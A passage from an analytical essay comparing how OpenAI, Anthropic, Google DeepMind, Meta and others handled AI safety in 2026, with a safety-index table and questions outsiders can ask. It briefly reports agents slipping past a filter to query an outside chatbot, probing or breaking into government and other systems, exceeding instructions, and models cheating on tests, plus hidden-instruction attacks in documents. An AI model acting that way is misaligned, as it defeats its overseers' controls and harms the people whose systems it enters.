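OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, about a month after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. By then, any large company would have had strong reasons to stop and investigate, whatever its mission. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. The dates of the pause come from Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

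Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India reports that an agent slipped past the filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then stopped the affected run. The Associated Press connects the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. *AI #195*, by the commentator Zvi, says GPT-6.2 Astra had come out by the time Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI must have resumed some of the paused work before that release, because it could hardly have tested or sold a model of this kind without letting it use tools.

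OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September that the company had acted on its own tests. The model had not harmed anyone outside the company. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had said in July that AI companies were planning to release new systems even if this was demonstrably unsafe, but OpenAI withheld this one. It may also have had a commercial reason, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to businesses, and it had a replacement on the market within two months.

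Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had disclosed the break-ins a month earlier. The pause may not have hurt Anthropic much, because it covered only the riskier training, and the company kept releasing models that autumn. Stopping only the dangerous work may be sensible, but outsiders learn less about a company's priorities from that than from a pause that delays a major product.

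Both companies had also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of them, though Zvi calls them only "somewhat" embedded. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic therefore had some effect within about three months.

### Developers inside Google and Meta

If a separate structure protects a safety mission, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave better than developers inside product companies. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and publishes the index about twice a year. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. The index converts the letter grades into numbers, from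 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them.

| Developer | Position | Overall | Governance | Safety framework | Control of extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate, with a trust | C+ (2.66) | B | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Separate, with a foundation | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Inside Google | C (2.01) | C− | C | D |
| Meta | Inside a product company | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
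| xAI | Owned by SpaceX | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Separate, with no guardian | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The two developers with mission guardians ranked highest, but the comparison is partly circular. Legal structure is one of the four governance indicators, so the reviewers could reward a company simply for having a trust. Averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0. This puts Google DeepMind almost level with OpenAI and far ahead of Meta, even though Google DeepMind's and Meta's researchers both work inside product companies.

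Mistral, a French developer, came last although no product company owns it. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most extreme risks. Independence evidently does little for safety if a developer's leaders don't think there is much to protect against.

The index has other limits. Companies control most of the evidence, and the institute can't check their claims or see how well they protect model weights. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. A published policy is also easier to grade than a habit of stopping when something looks wrong. American prison accreditation has the same weakness. Hart and colleagues found that its standards usually require written rules without specifying what the rules should say.

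Tests of the models themselves depend less on paperwork. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often models cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents, which succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time.

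Corporate structure is unlikely to explain results that vary so much between tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's smaller models, so the test of cheating didn't compare equivalent models. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but outsiders should still know about the connection when OpenAI's model comes first.

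The index has clearer evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that they did so before governments had a durable alternative in place. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation did not prevent the retreat at the two separate developers. All four companies also gave up earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

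Meta has also held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to remarks by Mark Zuckerberg that ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. Zuckerberg controls Meta and answers to no trust or foundation, so a developer can evidently delay a release without such a body to guard its mission.

### What else could explain the record

Public incidents explain much of what happened in 2026. The largest pauses came after agents had attacked or broken into real systems, when customers, journalists and politicians were asking questions. A developer with no safety mission might also have paused, to avoid lawsuits.

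Government action also explains some of the companies' safety behavior. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. That order did more to keep a model off the market than any known decision by Anthropic's trust. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Google and Meta did so along with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the law is a better explanation than corporate form.

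The effect of founders' beliefs is the hardest to separate from the effect of structure, because founders choose the structure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and then created the trust. They might have refused the Pentagon even without the trust, and they still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote. A clearer test will come if the founders leave and the trust has to deal with executives who care less about safety.

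DeepMind's history is some evidence that corporate structure matters as well as belief. Demis Hassabis has worried about AI risk for as long as Anthropic's founders have, but he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google. The index's reviewers found a gap between his public warnings and Google's conduct on policy, which they called largely uncooperative. Google also let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, over the objections of some DeepMind researchers. Anthropic could refuse similar terms because it had no parent company that could accept them on its behalf.

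But OpenAI is separate too, and it signed a similar agreement with the Pentagon. Independence seems to let a developer's leaders act on their beliefs, whatever those are. It doesn't give them a safety mission, and there is no public record of a mission guardian forcing one on unwilling executives.

### How much one decision proves

An outsider can judge how strongly a developer's action supports its claim to a safety mission by asking how likely a purely commercial developer would have been to do the same. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer takes its mission seriously. After a public disaster, a committed developer might pause 95 per cent of the time and a commercial one 80 per cent of the time. A pause should then raise the estimate to only 54 per cent.

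Outsiders can learn more about a developer's commitment to safety from one expensive refusal, such as turning away a very large customer, than from several pauses that any company would have made. Suppose, for illustration, that a committed developer would turn away such a customer 40 per cent of the time and a commercial one 5 per cent of the time. A refusal should then raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that the developer is committed from 50 to 89 per cent.

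The absence of a refusal proves much less. Suppose each of the invented developer's models has a 30 per cent chance of a flaw serious enough for the safety committee to hold it back. If the developer builds one model a year under a five-year contract, there is a 17 per cent chance that none of them has such a flaw. A developer that never held back a model could be careless, or it could have built five models without serious flaws. The committee's written reasons for approving each model would help outsiders tell the difference, so the developer should publish as much of them as it safely can.

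### Questions an outsider can ask

1. Has the developer ever refused its largest customer, and what did it cost? Anthropic refused the Pentagon, but that contract was worth less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Refusing Amazon or Google, which resell Claude and supply its computing, would be a much harder test.
2. Has it stopped a model before outsiders knew about the danger? OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. Its August pause came after the attack was public.
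3. Did it explain what had changed when it resumed? The explanation should answer the original reason for stopping. If an agent got past a filter, outsiders should look for evidence that the new filter works.
4. Did anyone with the power to stop a release use it against the chief executive's wishes? The minutes of the invented developer's safety committee would record this. No such case is public at OpenAI or Anthropic.
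5. Has it kept a costly promise after competitors dropped theirs? On pausing alone, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all fail.
6. Does it know how its customers use its models? Dario Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know how the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. A developer can't enforce a limit on use if it can't find out when a customer crosses it.
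7. Can people whom the developer neither pays nor can dismiss check its answers? The index's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The invented trustees' evaluators come closer, since the developer can't dismiss them, but the money for their work still comes from the developer.
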